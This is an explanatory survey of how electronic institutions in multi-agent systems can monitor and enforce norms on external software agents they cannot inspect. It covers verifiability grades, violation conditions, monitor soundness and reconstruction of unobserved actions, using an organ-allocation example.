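# Verifiability of Norms: What an Institution Can Observe of External Agents and How Far to Trust Reports It Cannot Check

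## Institutions, external agents and the predicates in their norms

The verifiability of a norm is how far the people or software applying it can find out whether anyone has kept it. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something or bring something about, often under a condition and with a deadline. Tax offices and transplant services have long had rules they could only partly check. Researchers on multi-agent systems (systems in which many programs, sometimes alongside people, interact) faced a more acute form of this problem in the early 2000s, when they tried to make software apply norms to programs written by others.

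*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (De Vos, 2025) defines an institution as a set of rules that classes some of an agent's actions, though not necessarily all, as correct or incorrect. The word also covers the body or software that states the rules, records what it has itself observed, and reacts to violations. A setting governed by such rules is called an electronic institution. De Vos traces one line of this work to Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis on fish auctions, which remained the standard example for years. *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that lets software buyers bid remotely in several Mediterranean auction houses at once. These buyers have the same information as the human buyers in the room, and the price drops four times a second.

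Esteva, Padget and Sierra (2002), in *Formalizing a language for institutions and norms*, present electronic institutions as a way to establish trust. An electronic market lacks the premises and assets that reassure newcomers to a physical one. Published norms, which software applies to everyone, were meant to provide that reassurance instead.

### ISLANDER and AMELI

The best-known tools for specifying and running institutions are ISLANDER, a graphical tool in which a designer writes an institution's rules, and AMELI, a platform that runs the resulting specification.

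An ISLANDER specification starts from roles, which are standard patterns of behaviour such as buyer, seller or auctioneer. Agents in these roles meet in scenes, which are group conversations with a fixed protocol. The designer draws the protocol as a graph whose nodes are states of the conversation and whose arcs are labelled with the kinds of message that move it from one state to the next. Any message without an arc from the current node is forbidden. A larger graph, the performative structure, connects the scenes and fixes which roles may pass from one to another. In a double auction, for instance, traders first gather in a meeting room. When enough of them want the same commodity, a manager opens a trading room, where they become buyers and sellers.

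Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum note in a footnote to *Norms in Multiagent Systems* that ISLANDER treats the whole system as a dialogue, so messages are the only actions it can model or control. In the fish auction, for example, a buyer settles a bill by sending a message that contains the amount. The freshness of the fish is not in the model unless some agent sends a message about it.

AMELI (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) puts a piece of its own software, called a governor, between each outside agent and everybody else. To speak in a scene, an agent sends a request to its governor, which forwards it to a scene manager that holds the protocol and the current state of the conversation. If the message matches an arc leaving the current state, and any constraint on that arc holds, the scene manager moves the scene to its next state and sends the message to the addressees' governors,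 which deliver it. Otherwise the governor tells the sender that the action has failed. In the paper's worked example, a buyer called BIGWire tries to demand zero units at 18 euros, and the action fails because a constraint rules it out.

Governors also track each agent's pending obligations. When an agent accepts an offer, one rule adds "must pay" to that agent's obligations, and another removes it once the agent has sent the payment message. AMELI stores each pending obligation as a triple of agent, message and scene, so the obligation is always to send a message.

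### Agents as black boxes

An external agent is a participant that someone else has built or runs. Esteva and colleagues designed AMELI for participants who may be self-interested and whose programs may be written by different people, in different languages and with different architectures. They conclude that nobody can assume the agents will follow the rules. AMELI only requires a new agent to be able to open a communication channel. This openness is a selling point, but it also means that the platform admits agents without any information about how they work.

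Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues explicitly assume that an institution can neither observe nor control an external agent's internal state. The institution therefore cannot remove a forbidden action from an agent's goals or add an obligatory one to its intentions. Nor can it tell whether a buyer intends to pay or default until the money is due.

The institution's inability to see inside agents is a design assumption that could be relaxed, for example by admitting only agents whose source code the institution has inspected. But then the institution would no longer be open in the sense that Esteva and colleagues wanted, and someone would have to do the inspecting. Under the assumption, the institution can enforce norms only on outward conduct that leaves some trace with it.

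### What a norm is made of

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give a small grammar for norms. Stripped of some brackets, its main form is

`OBLIGED | PERMITTED | FORBIDDEN (agent, S IF C)`

where S is either a state of affairs or an action, in both cases with or without a deadline (BEFORE or AFTER some point), and C is an optional condition. A ban on a buyer's account falling below zero concerns a state. A ban on sellers bidding concerns an action. One of their conditional norms comes from Dutch police registers: a user who enters data about a suspect must also enter the source of the data. The grammar has a second form too, for norms about norms, as when Spain's national transplant organisation has a duty to enforce the ban on selling organs.

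A conditional obligation becomes active when its condition comes true, but the agent has not yet violated it. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues allow a reaction time, whose length depends on the domain, and count a violation only after that time has run out. A monitor (the part of the institution that reads the record and decides whether an agent has complied) therefore has to establish when the norm became active as well as what the agent then did.

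A norm's predicates are the conditions and actions that fill its slots. The grammar does not require them to be observable. A designer can write "the account is below zero" and "the officer has more information than the case needs" in the same notation, although a program can look up the account balance and has no obvious way to check the second condition. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore sort predicates by how an institution could check them, from those that software can test at any moment to those that it can check only indirectly.

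### Regimentation and enforcement

An institution can implement a norm through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, for instance by blocking a message, while enforcement detects violations and responds with a sanction or a repair. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues illustrate both with a train station in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. Ticket gates regiment the norm that passengers must hold a ticket, while a station without gates can enforce it by fining people found on the platform without one. In their sample program, a person on the platform without a ticket is fined 10 euros, and the program never lets a passenger without a ticket board the train.

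Dastani and colleagues say that regimentation sharply reduces agents' autonomy, and Vázquez-Salceda et al. (2005) make the same complaint about ISLANDER, whose protocols they find so rigid that agents have no room to act on their own. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also hold that an institution can prevent unwanted behaviour only if it fully controls the agent concerned. This is slightly too strict for messages, since AMELI can stop a bad bid by fully controlling the channel, even though it has no control over the agents, but they are right about anything that happens outside the channel.

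Dastani and colleagues go further and claim that ISLANDER and AMELI only regiment norms, so that agents there can never violate one. That is a fair description of the scene protocols, but it fits the pending obligations badly, because neither of the two rules that maintain the list makes an agent fulfil an obligation. A designer could stop an agent with unmet obligations from moving to another scene, since Sierra and colleagues make such moves depend partly on an agent's commitments, but this would have no effect on a program that has stopped responding. The main thing ISLANDER and AMELI lacked was a way to react to violations. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues point out that ISLANDER had no means of specifying sanctions, and adding them was one purpose of their own proposal.

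Dastani and colleagues stress that enforcement depends on observation, since a station can fine only the violators it detects. Regimentation depends on it too, though they do not dwell on this. A gate that opens for ticket-holders must be able to read tickets. Their programming language avoids the difficulty by assuming that the system observes every external action and computes its effects itself. This assumption is harmless in a simulated station, but it would be false in a hospital.

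### The running example: allocating organs

Organ transplantation was this research's most serious test case. *Formalizing an electronic institution for the distribution of human tissues*, by Vazquez-Salceda, Padget and colleagues, specified an institution called Carrel in ISLANDER, and *The organ allocation process*, by Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and colleagues, extended it from tissues to organs. De Vos depicts Carrel as a set of rooms. A hospital's agent asks for admission at reception and presents a certificate. It then sends a message offering an organ, which gives the organ's type and parameters, how long it is available and information about the donor. The room's manager marks the offer as acceptable or faulty, and the agent can go on to the room where organs and recipients are matched. At this point the institution knows only what the hospital's message said about the donor.

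In a simplified version, the two external agents are a hospital that offers organs and an allocator that assigns them to recipients. An institution carries their messages and runs a clock. Of the four norms that apply, the first two come from Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, and the other two are invented for illustration.

- **Heart deadline:** the allocator must assign a heart to a recipient within six hours of its extraction.
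- **Compatibility:** the allocator must not assign an organ before it has ensured that organ and recipient are compatible.
- **Blood group (invented):** the hospital must report the donor's blood group truthfully.
- **Favouritism (invented):** the allocator must not choose a recipient out of favouritism.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues specify detection, a sanction and a repair for the compatibility norm. An alarm goes off when an assignment is starting, and the monitor checks whether the allocator has already done the action "ensure compatibility". If the allocator has not, the sanction is that the institution informs a board. The repair is to stop the assignment, log the incident, wait until the compatibility check is done, and then resume. The example falls between the two methods, because halting an assignment at its start comes close to making the violation impossible.

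*From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour* (Vázquez-Salceda, 2005) gives an example of what a monitor checks when a norm requires an agent to ensure something. In a sister norm to the allocator's, the transplant organisation must ensure the quality of an organ before assigning it. AMELI implements this as an obligation to utter the message "quality ensured", and a violation is an assignment in the record without that message. An agent that sends the message without ever examining the organ therefore complies fully with the implemented norm. The same slides include a ban on discriminating between recipients by age, with the remark that the procedure contains no action called "discriminate", a problem that also affects the favouritism norm.

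Taken apart into predicates, the four norms look like this.

| Predicate | Norm | Who can see whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator has assigned the organ | Heart deadline, compatibility | The institution: assigning is a message |
| The surgeons extracted the heart at time t | Heart deadline | The hospital; the institution has only its report |
| Six hours have passed since t | Heart deadline | The institution, if t is right |
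| The allocator has declared the organ compatible | Compatibility | The institution |
| The organ and the recipient are compatible | Compatibility | Whoever tests both |
| The hospital has reported blood group g | Blood group | The institution |
| The donor's blood group is g | Blood group | The hospital's laboratory, or anyone else with a sample |
| The hospital believes what it reported | Blood group | The hospital |
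| The allocator chose out of favouritism | Favouritism | The allocator, if anyone |

The heart deadline binds the allocator, but it runs from the extraction, which only the hospital witnessed. Checking it looks like the easiest of the four because it only requires subtracting one time from another, but the result depends on the time the hospital enters. If the hospital enters the extraction an hour late, an allocator that took six and a half hours appears to have complied. If the hospital enters it an hour early, an allocator that met the deadline may be sanctioned.

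"Truthfully" in the blood-group norm covers two predicates, that the report is correct and that the hospital believes it, and one can hold without the other. A hospital whose laboratory has mixed up two samples reports a false blood group in good faith. A second test of the donor's blood would reveal the error, but not whether the hospital had lied. Favouritism is even harder to detect, because the allocator's messages may be the same whether it picked a patient on medical grounds or as a favour. The difference lies only in the allocator's internal reasoning, which the institution cannot inspect under the black-box assumption.

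The institution has no such difficulty with the assignment itself. The assignment is an institutional fact, meaning that it holds because the institution's own rules count a certain message as the assignment, and the institution has that message. Blood groups and extraction times hold or not regardless of any message.

Which predicates can an institution enforce a norm on, and with what evidence? And what should it do with a report, such as the donor's blood group, that it needs to allocate the organ but cannot check in the time available?

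## Five grades of verifiability

According to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, how an institution should enforce a norm depends on whether the checks involved are verifiable and whether they are computational. A check is verifiable if a machine acting for the institution can carry it out, given the necessary time and resources. It is computational if the machine can carry it out at any moment, quickly and with few resources. Looking up an account balance is both, while searching ten years of auction logs for a single bid is verifiable but not computational. Every computational check is also verifiable, so only three combinations are possible. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues get five grades by splitting the checks that are verifiable but not computational into two groups, and the checks that are neither into two more.

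### The grades

The easiest conditions to verify are those that software can check immediately. For example, a user of a Dutch police register may appoint regular users if he or she has full control over the register. Any open multi-agent platform needs an authorisation system for security, so the user's access level is always available, and the guideline is to check it when needed. This rule is a permission, and as Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007), nobody can violate a permission. In practice, the software enforces the other half of the rule, that users without full control may not appoint anyone.

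Some checks are slow only because the institution hasn't arranged to record the right information in advance. Suppose a buyer must make at least one bid before leaving the auction house. When the buyer tries to leave, the institution could search the logs of every auction round, which may take a lot of computing. If the platform has kept a list of each buyer's bids, or just a yes-or-no record of whether each buyer has bid, the institution can check immediately. For conditions that are checkable with added machinery like this, the guideline is to build the machinery and then use it for the check.

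Other checks still take too many resources to run all the time. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend postponing them and compare this to garbage collection, in which a computer periodically frees memory a program no longer needs. The institution can run the checks when the system is idle, on a schedule (such as nightly or weekly), or at random, as airports do with passengers. Violations then go unnoticed for a while, and random checks may miss some. The paper gives no example of a norm in this grade.

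Some conditions are decidable only by others, because the system lacks the information to check them and more computing power would not help. For example, the administrator of a police register must correct any incorrect data. The system holds a suspect's recorded address, but it cannot tell whether the address is wrong without another source to compare it with. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues call such a condition "observable but not decidable". This may confuse readers who know the term from logic, where a problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves every instance of it. In the register, the system lacks information rather than an algorithm. Someone else may have that information, so the guideline is to delegate the check, but only if the system cannot do it itself.

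Finally, the institution can observe some conditions only indirectly. These include an agent's internal states, its internal actions, such as reasoning, and outward actions that the system cannot detect. The paper's example of an undetectable action is a secret message between auctioneers. The guideline is to find another condition or action that the institution can observe and that may indicate the violation. For instance, two auctioneers who always close at the same price may be in contact, but they may also just be selling to the same buyers.

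### Alarms and clocks

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose two main additional mechanisms, an action alarm and a clock trigger, to save work for enforcers, the agents that apply norms on the institution's behalf. When many agents act on a platform at the same time, an enforcer that tried to examine every action would soon be overloaded. With an action alarm, the enforcer instead puts the actions it needs to know about on a black list, and the platform alerts it when an agent attempts to start one, is performing it, or has finished it.

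Actions on the black list are not necessarily forbidden. For example, assigning organs is the allocator's job, but an enforcer may still want to know about every assignment. The alarm only detects that the action has occurred, and the enforcer has to work out whether the action was legal in the circumstances.

When people act through a user interface, the designer can build the alarm into it. Users of the police register enter suspects' data through a special form, so the interface can alert the enforcer when someone submits the form. The institution would use this alert to catch a user who enters data about a suspect without naming the source.

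The alarm works only for actions in the institution's ontology, the formal vocabulary that also specifies how to monitor each action. An enforcer can put "assign" on the black list but not "discriminate", which is not an action in the procedure.

An action alarm can't detect a missed deadline, because there is no action to set it off. The institution could check every pending deadline every second, but that takes a lot of computation when there are many deadlines. The clock trigger, a platform service, signals when a deadline has passed, and the enforcer checks only then.

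The clock affects whether the check is correct, as well as how much work it takes. Aldewereld and colleagues translate an obligation to send a message before a deadline D into a test for violation, which is met if there is no time T before D at which the agent sent the message. If the monitor applies this test to the messages sent so far, it will also flag an agent that hasn't sent the message yet but still has several hours to do so. The monitor therefore has to wait until the clock signals the deadline before applying the test.

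### The violation record

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest storing each norm together with what the institution needs to enforce it. Such a record has five parts:

- the norm condition, which determines when the norm is active and when the agent has achieved what it requires;
- the violation condition, a formula that is true when an agent has violated the norm;
- the detection mechanism, such as an alarm followed by a check;
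- the sanction, which may be direct, like a fine or expulsion, or indirect, like a loss of reputation;
- the repairs, a plan for returning the system to an acceptable state.

The violation condition follows from the form of the norm. If an agent must bring about P when C holds, the formula is

`C AND NOT P`

which describes a state where the norm is active and the agent has not acted on it. Because agents get some time to react, the monitor evaluates P only once that time is up. If an agent is forbidden to do A when C holds, the formula is `C AND A`. Aldewereld and colleagues give similar translations for norms with deadlines. They leave out unconditional obligations, since an agent under one of these would have to send the same message all the time.

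For the compatibility norm in the organ example, the violation condition is

`NOT done(ensure_compatibility) AND done(assign)`

The record uses one alarm for when an assignment starts and another for when the allocator finishes the compatibility check. The second alarm signals to the enforcer that it can let the assignment resume.

The parts of this record are not quite consistent. When the first alarm goes off, `done(assign)` is still false, and the repair plan keeps it false until the allocator has done the check. If the plan works, the violation condition never becomes true, but the sanction is still to inform the board that the allocator made the assignment without the check. The sanction should instead be to inform the board of an attempt. Alternatively, the designer could set the alarm for completed assignments. The message to the board would then be true, but the repair plan would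 have to undo an assignment, perhaps with the heart already on its way.

Someone also has to make sure that enforcers impose the sanctions. Aldewereld and colleagues treat a sanction as an obligation on the enforcer. In their example, when an agent smokes in a scene, an enforcer must reduce the agent's credit by 50. The enforcer does this by sending a message, so the institution can easily detect a failure to do it and treat that failure as a further violation. The institution can detect the smoking this easily only because the agent smokes by sending a message to everyone in the scene, and it would miss a smoker who sent no message.

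### Grading the organ example

The predicates in the four organ norms fall into four of the five grades.

| Predicate | Grade | How the institution could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator has declared the organ compatible | Checkable at once | Look up the message |
| The hospital has reported blood group g | Checkable at once | Look up the message |
| The allocator has assigned the organ | Checkable with added machinery | Set an action alarm |
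| Six hours have passed since the extraction | Checkable with added machinery | Set a clock trigger from the reported time |
| The surgeons extracted the heart at time t | Decidable only by others | Ask someone who was in the operating theatre |
| The organ and the recipient are compatible | Decidable only by others | Have a laboratory test both |
| The donor's blood group is g | Decidable only by others | Have a laboratory test another sample |
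| The hospital believes what it reported | Observable only indirectly | Compare the report with the result the hospital received from its laboratory |
| The allocator chose out of favouritism | Observable only indirectly, if at all | Compare its choices with the patients it passed over |

None of these predicates is in the grade of checks too demanding to run all the time, but the suggested check for favouritism could easily belong in it. To find a pattern, the institution might have to compare several years of assignments with everyone on the waiting list at the time of each, a check it would run at night or on the weekend. When an institution replaces a predicate it cannot observe with one it can, the replacement has its own grade.

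The table also grades what agents have said as easier to verify than whether it is true. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) draw a similar line in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, which formalises the privacy rule of HIPAA, an American law on health information. They call a predicate objective if a program can decide it from logs or by calculation, and subjective if it needs human input. Whether a sender has tagged a message as containing a patient's medical history is objective, but whether the message does contain it is subjective, because the message may be in ordinary language.

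Garg and colleagues estimate that, of HIPAA's 84 clauses about transmitting health information, a program could settle every predicate in 17 and at least 80 per cent of the predicates in another 24. In the other 43 clauses, about half of the total, people would have to settle more than a fifth of the predicates. These estimates assume that the logs contain the objective facts. They do not measure how often a person would have to step in, because a program can sometimes decide a case without settling every predicate.

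### Deciding a norm when a predicate is unknown

Garg and colleagues label each basic statement about a case as true, false or unknown. Two statements joined by "and" are false together if either is false, even if the other is unknown. Applying this rule to `C AND NOT P`, the violation condition for a conditional obligation, gives the following results.

| | P true | P false | P unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
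| **C true** | No violation | Violation | Unknown |
| **C false** | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| **C unknown** | No violation | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose an administrator must correct incorrect data. C is "the data are incorrect", which the system cannot decide, and P is "the administrator has corrected them". If the log contains a correction, P is true and the administrator has not violated the norm, whether or not the data were wrong. The system can then close the case without asking anyone. If the log contains no correction by the end of the reaction time, the system cannot determine whether the administrator violated the norm until somebody finds out whether the data were wrong.

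This works only if P refers to entering a correction. If P means that the data are now correct, an administrator who replaces one wrong address with another has not fulfilled the norm, and the system cannot detect this. The designer has to choose between a fulfilment condition that software can check and one that reflects the purpose of the norm.

The table has only one cell with a violation, and both predicates are known there. So if an institution can never find out whether C holds, it can sometimes clear an agent but can never show that the agent violated the norm. If it can never find out whether P holds, it can't show a violation either, and it can clear the agent only when C is false. This seriously limits norms of this form, because sanctions are not much of a threat if the institution can never establish a violation.

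A norm can be easier to enforce when it offers more than one way to comply. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a hospital may send a patient's health information to someone only if the patient has consented, or if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. The hospital labels each message with a purpose, but Garg and colleagues assume that only a person can decide whether that purpose counts as treatment. Someone has to make that judgment only when the recipient is the patient's doctor and the patient has not consented. If the patient has consented, the hospital has complied whatever the purpose, and if the patient has not consented and the recipient is not the patient's doctor, the hospital has violated the policy.

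Garg and colleagues' algorithm automates this kind of reasoning. It replaces every predicate it can settle with "true" or "false" and returns the rest as a "residual policy". In the hospital example, the residual policy for a message sent to the patient's doctor without consent simplifies to the question of whether the purpose was treatment. This fits the guideline to delegate only the checks that the system cannot do, because it spares people questions whose answers would make no difference.

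Evaluating norms with three values can miss a conclusion when the same unknown predicate occurs in two norms. Suppose the administrator must correct an entry if it is wrong and confirm it if it is right, and the log contains neither a correction nor a confirmation by the deadline. The administrator has certainly violated one of the two norms, but the table gives "unknown" for each. Garg and colleagues' definitions also make the statement that the administrator violated one or the other unknown, because an "or" statement is true under them only if at least one of its halves is known to be true. To reach the right conclusion, a monitor would have to consider separately the case where the entry is right and the case where it is wrong.

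### Access, cost and overlapping grades

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues partly present their grades as grades of norms. For example, a norm belongs to the easiest grade only if the institution can easily check every predicate and action in it. Extending this to grade every norm by its hardest predicate would be too pessimistic, because the institution can sometimes tell whether a norm was violated without checking that predicate. It makes more sense to grade the predicates and then work out, from the violation condition, which combinations of answers would settle whether the norm was violated.

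A predicate's grade also depends on who is checking. Garg and colleagues describe an organisation that logs messages at one site and people's roles at another. An auditor with access only to the first site has to treat "the recipient is the patient's doctor" as unknown, while one with access to both could look it up. If the organ institution ran its own laboratory and received a sample of every donor's blood, it could check blood groups itself, at a cost. Grades can also change with technology. In 2011 Garg and colleagues relied on people to judge what a message contains. A language model could now do much of this, though it would make some mistakes.

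The five grades mix the question of how much time or computation a check takes with the question of whether the institution has access to the necessary evidence. The three easier grades differ only in time and computation, and a programmer can sometimes move a predicate between them in an afternoon. For example, checking whether a buyer has bid takes too much computation to run all the time, but it becomes a simple lookup once someone adds the list of bids. The two harder grades concern access. A predicate can be difficult in both ways, as when another blood test requires an outside laboratory and the result would come too late to affect the allocation of a heart. Under the classification, the institution should still delegate this test.

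The two harder grades also overlap with each other. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, gives an example from mWater, a simulated market for water rights that they built based on Spanish regulations. One norm allows people to draw water at a given point only if they own the right to it or have bought its use. Another requires the parties to register a sale within fifteen days, but a local rule leaves it to them to start the registration.

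In the scenario, a seller sells the use of a water right for some period, and neither party registers the sale. The seller then sells the same right to a second buyer for an overlapping period, and this buyer registers the sale. When the second buyer tries to take the water, there is none, because the first buyer is using it. The second buyer files a grievance accusing the first of drawing water without a right to it. The first buyer produces the earlier agreement, and a jury eventually finds that the seller sold the right twice and sanctions both the seller and the first buyer for failing to register their sale.

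Drawing water happens outside the market, where the software cannot detect it, so one definition classes it as observable only indirectly. Another classes it as decidable by others, because anyone who finds the water gone can see that something is wrong. The definitions overlap because one is about what the system can detect and the other is about what anyone else can find out. An agent's private reasoning and a secret message between auctioneers are similarly in the same grade because the system can detect neither, although a third auctioneer might overhear the message.

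Criado and colleagues also describe a classification by Tina Balke that sorts enforcement by whether the agent itself, another party to the transaction, or a third party observes the conduct. This avoids the overlap and draws attention to whether the observer has an interest in the outcome, which the five grades leave out. But it doesn't cover cost, so an institution would need both classifications.

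In the simulation, the first sale takes place at one of the market's own trading tables, so a clock trigger could apparently have flagged the missing registration after fifteen days. Criado and colleagues treat the missing registration as unobservable because they are modelling real river basins, where nobody can monitor every negotiation between water users. The market there depends on complaints, and people complain only when they notice a problem. If there had been enough water for both buyers, the double sale might never have been discovered.

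## What an incomplete record can and cannot prove

In the water market, the register shows the same entry for the second sale whether or not the seller had already sold that water to someone else. Someone who sees only the register therefore cannot distinguish an honest sale from a double one. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) build a general account of monitoring on this idea in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, defining a monitor by which histories it can tell apart.

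A history is everything that happens in the system, including whatever the monitor misses. A norm divides the possible histories into those that comply with it and those that violate it. For each history r, the monitor has a set of candidates, m(r), which are the histories that could have happened given what it observed. If the monitor observes everything, r is the only candidate. If it observes nothing, every possible history is a candidate. The verdict then depends on the candidates:

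- if all of them violate the norm, the monitor reports a violation;
- if all of them comply, it reports compliance;
- if some violate the norm and others comply, it reports neither.

A monitor is sound if it never reports a violation that did not happen, and complete if it never misses one that did. The monitor reports a violation only when every candidate history is a violation, so it is sound as long as the true history is always among the candidates. Completeness is much more demanding, because the monitor misses a violation if even one compliant history looks the same as the violating one.

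This happens easily with the heart deadline, which depends on the hospital's report. Suppose the hospital reports that surgeons extracted the heart at 13:00, and the allocator assigns it at 18:30. The record would be the same if the surgeons had actually extracted the heart at 12:00, in which case the allocator missed the deadline. A monitor that keeps both possibilities open therefore cannot reach a verdict.

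A monitor that accepts the reported time as the true time will reach a verdict, but it does so by discarding the second candidate, which may be what happened. Bulling and colleagues compare a monitor that excludes the true history to a noisy camera, which may show something that never took place. An institution that treats reports as observations therefore reaches more verdicts, but they are no longer guaranteed to be sound.

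### Records that stop at the present

Bulling and colleagues' histories are infinite, but a working monitor has only a record up to the present. For this case they point to runtime verification, which means checking a program's behaviour while it runs. In a method by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, the monitor treats the future like anything else it has not observed, and checks the rule against every way the record could continue. The verdict is "true" if the rule holds in all the continuations, "false" if it holds in none of them, and "unknown" otherwise.

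If an allocator is obliged to assign a particular heart but has no deadline, no finite record can show a violation, because however long it has waited, it could still send the assignment next. For a standing prohibition, a finite record can show a violation but not permanent compliance. One assignment without a compatibility check violates the compatibility norm, but even after ten years without a violation, there could still be one tomorrow. For some norms, a monitor can never establish either violation or compliance. If every offer must eventually receive an answer, the monitor can't establish a violation because a late answer is always possible, and it can't establish compliance because a new offer might never be answered.

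| Norm | Can a finite record show a violation? | Can it show final fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator must assign this heart | No | Yes |
| The allocator must never assign an organ before ensuring compatibility | Yes | No |
| Every offer must eventually receive an answer | No | No |
| The allocator must assign this heart within six hours of its extraction | Yes | Yes |

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes which rules can be enforced by software, such as a firewall, that watches a program step by step and stops it before it breaks a rule. The software observes one execution of the program at a time, so the rule has to be one that each execution satisfies or violates by itself. The software also cannot let the program break the rule and correct the violation later, because the program might stop first. It must reject, within a finite number of steps, any execution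 that violates the rule.

Rules that meet these three requirements are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and if it does happen, nothing later can undo the violation. For example, a rule might prohibit a program from sending messages after it reads a file. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, and it is never too late for it to happen.

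Schneider uses availability to show how a time limit can turn a rule into a safety property. A rule that no user may be denied a resource forever is not a safety property, because the user could always get access later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one, because a wait that has exceeded the maximum cannot become shorter. The six-hour limit does the same for the heart. If the allocator has not assigned the heart by then, assigning it later does not undo the missed deadline.

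With a deadline, the institution can detect a violation but can't necessarily prevent it. It can block a message, but it can't make the allocator send one, and it can't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider likewise notes that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism of the kind he studies.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study how an institution can use blocking to enforce an obligation that has no deadline. In their simplest example, a system can either stay in its first state or move to a second, where the obligation is fulfilled. If the institution blocks staying from the start, the system fulfils the obligation but cannot wait one step first, which the norm allows. If the institution always allows staying, the system may stay there forever and never fulfil the obligation. They prove that no blocking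 rule allows exactly the histories that comply. In this example, any blocking rule that ensures fulfilment has to cut off the waiting at some point, which sets a deadline that the norm does not contain.

Schneider's requirement that each execution can be judged by itself also excludes a kind of rule for which a deadline doesn't help. His example is a ban on information flowing from one variable to another. To tell whether the second variable depends on the first, one has to know what value the second would have had in other executions. The ban on discriminating between transplant recipients by age seems to have the same structure. To know whether a patient's age made a difference, the institution would have to know whom the allocator would have chosen if the patient had been younger, which even a perfect record of a single decision doesn't include. The institution would have to compare many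 decisions, or give the allocator pairs of test cases that differ only in age.

### Inferring unseen actions

If a norm has a deadline, waiting eventually removes the uncertainty about the future, but it does not reveal past actions that the institution could not see. Every message on a platform like AMELI passes through the platform, so if the log contains no assignment, the allocator did not make one. For actions outside the platform, a missing record does not prove whether the action happened.

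Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, consider a monitor that knows only some of the agents' actions. It can conclude that an agent fulfilled an obligation if it has a record of the required action, and that an agent violated a prohibition if it has a record of the forbidden one. To conclude that an agent violated an obligation or complied with a prohibition, it has to know what every agent did. Criado and Such propose inferring some of the unseen actions from the ones the monitor did observe.

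In their example, a building has six offices, called a to f, and three robots move between them in rounds. A robot may not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The monitor knows where each robot starts.

| Robot | Starts in | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | moves to b, on camera | moves to c, on camera |
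| r2 | d | moves to a, unseen | moves to e, unseen |
| r3 | e | moves to a, unseen | moves to b, on camera |

In the first round, r2 and r3 both violate the norm because r1 was in office a when the round began. An ordinary monitor uses only the moves on camera, so it detects neither violation. Criado and Such work through only the first round. Read literally, the norm is violated again in the second round when r3 enters b, because r1 was in b when that round began. A camera records this violation.

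They describe two methods. One, full reconstruction, lists every combination of moves by the unseen robots that fits the monitor's information about the situation before and after the round. In the first round, r3 could have gone from e to a, d or f, but a camera recorded it leaving a in the second round, so it must have gone to a. Robot r2 could have gone from d to a or e. In both remaining combinations r3 went to a, while r2 went to a in one and to e in the other. The monitor accepts only the moves that occur in every combination. Here that is r3's move to a, so the monitor detects r3's violation but misses r2's.

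Approximate reconstruction lists each unseen robot's possible moves separately, without checking whether different robots' moves are compatible. If a robot has only one possible move, the monitor adds it to the record. If it has several and the norm forbids all of them, the monitor concludes that the robot violated the norm, even though it can't tell which move the robot made. Criado and Such call a violation "identified" when the monitor can determine the forbidden move and "discovered" when it can't. In the example, the monitor identifies r3's violation. It also discovers r2's, because r2 could only have gone to a or e, and other robots occupied both.

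The cruder method finds more violations here because full reconstruction looks for moves that all the combinations share, while Bulling and colleagues' definition requires only that every candidate history violate the norm. Since r2 breaks the norm in both combinations, a monitor that applied their test to the full list would catch it too.

Approximate reconstruction takes less computation than full reconstruction. For n agents and k possible actions, counting each robot's move along each corridor as a separate action, Criado and Such estimate that full reconstruction takes on the order of n^k steps in the worst case, and the approximation n²k. With ten agents and twenty actions, that is 10^20 steps compared with 2,000.

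### How much reconstruction finds

Criado and Such tested the methods in simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, placing corridors and cameras at random. The table gives the percentage of all violations that each monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
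| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 40 per cent of corridors, approximate reconstruction raised the share of detected violations from 31 to 52 per cent without new equipment. Full reconstruction was too slow for these buildings, so Criado and Such compared it with the other methods in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. With the same camera coverage, the ordinary monitor found 32 per cent of violations, full reconstruction found 68 per cent, and the approximation identified 67 per cent and discovered another 5 per cent.

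The approximation did less well in a second set of simulations, which had more complicated rules and some actions that were possible only in combination with others. With up to five agents and a 40 per cent chance of observing each action, full reconstruction found 56 per cent of violations, the approximation found 45 per cent, and the ordinary monitor found 32 per cent.

Reconstruction helps much more when agents have few options. In the large buildings, when there were only as many corridors as offices, the approximation identified 98 per cent of violations and the ordinary monitor found 51 per cent. When corridors connected every office directly to every other, the approximation identified 49 per cent and discovered another 7, while the ordinary monitor found 42 per cent. A robot's unseen move is easier to infer when there is only one way out of an office. Hospital staff have many more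 options, so an institution should probably expect results closer to the lower figures.

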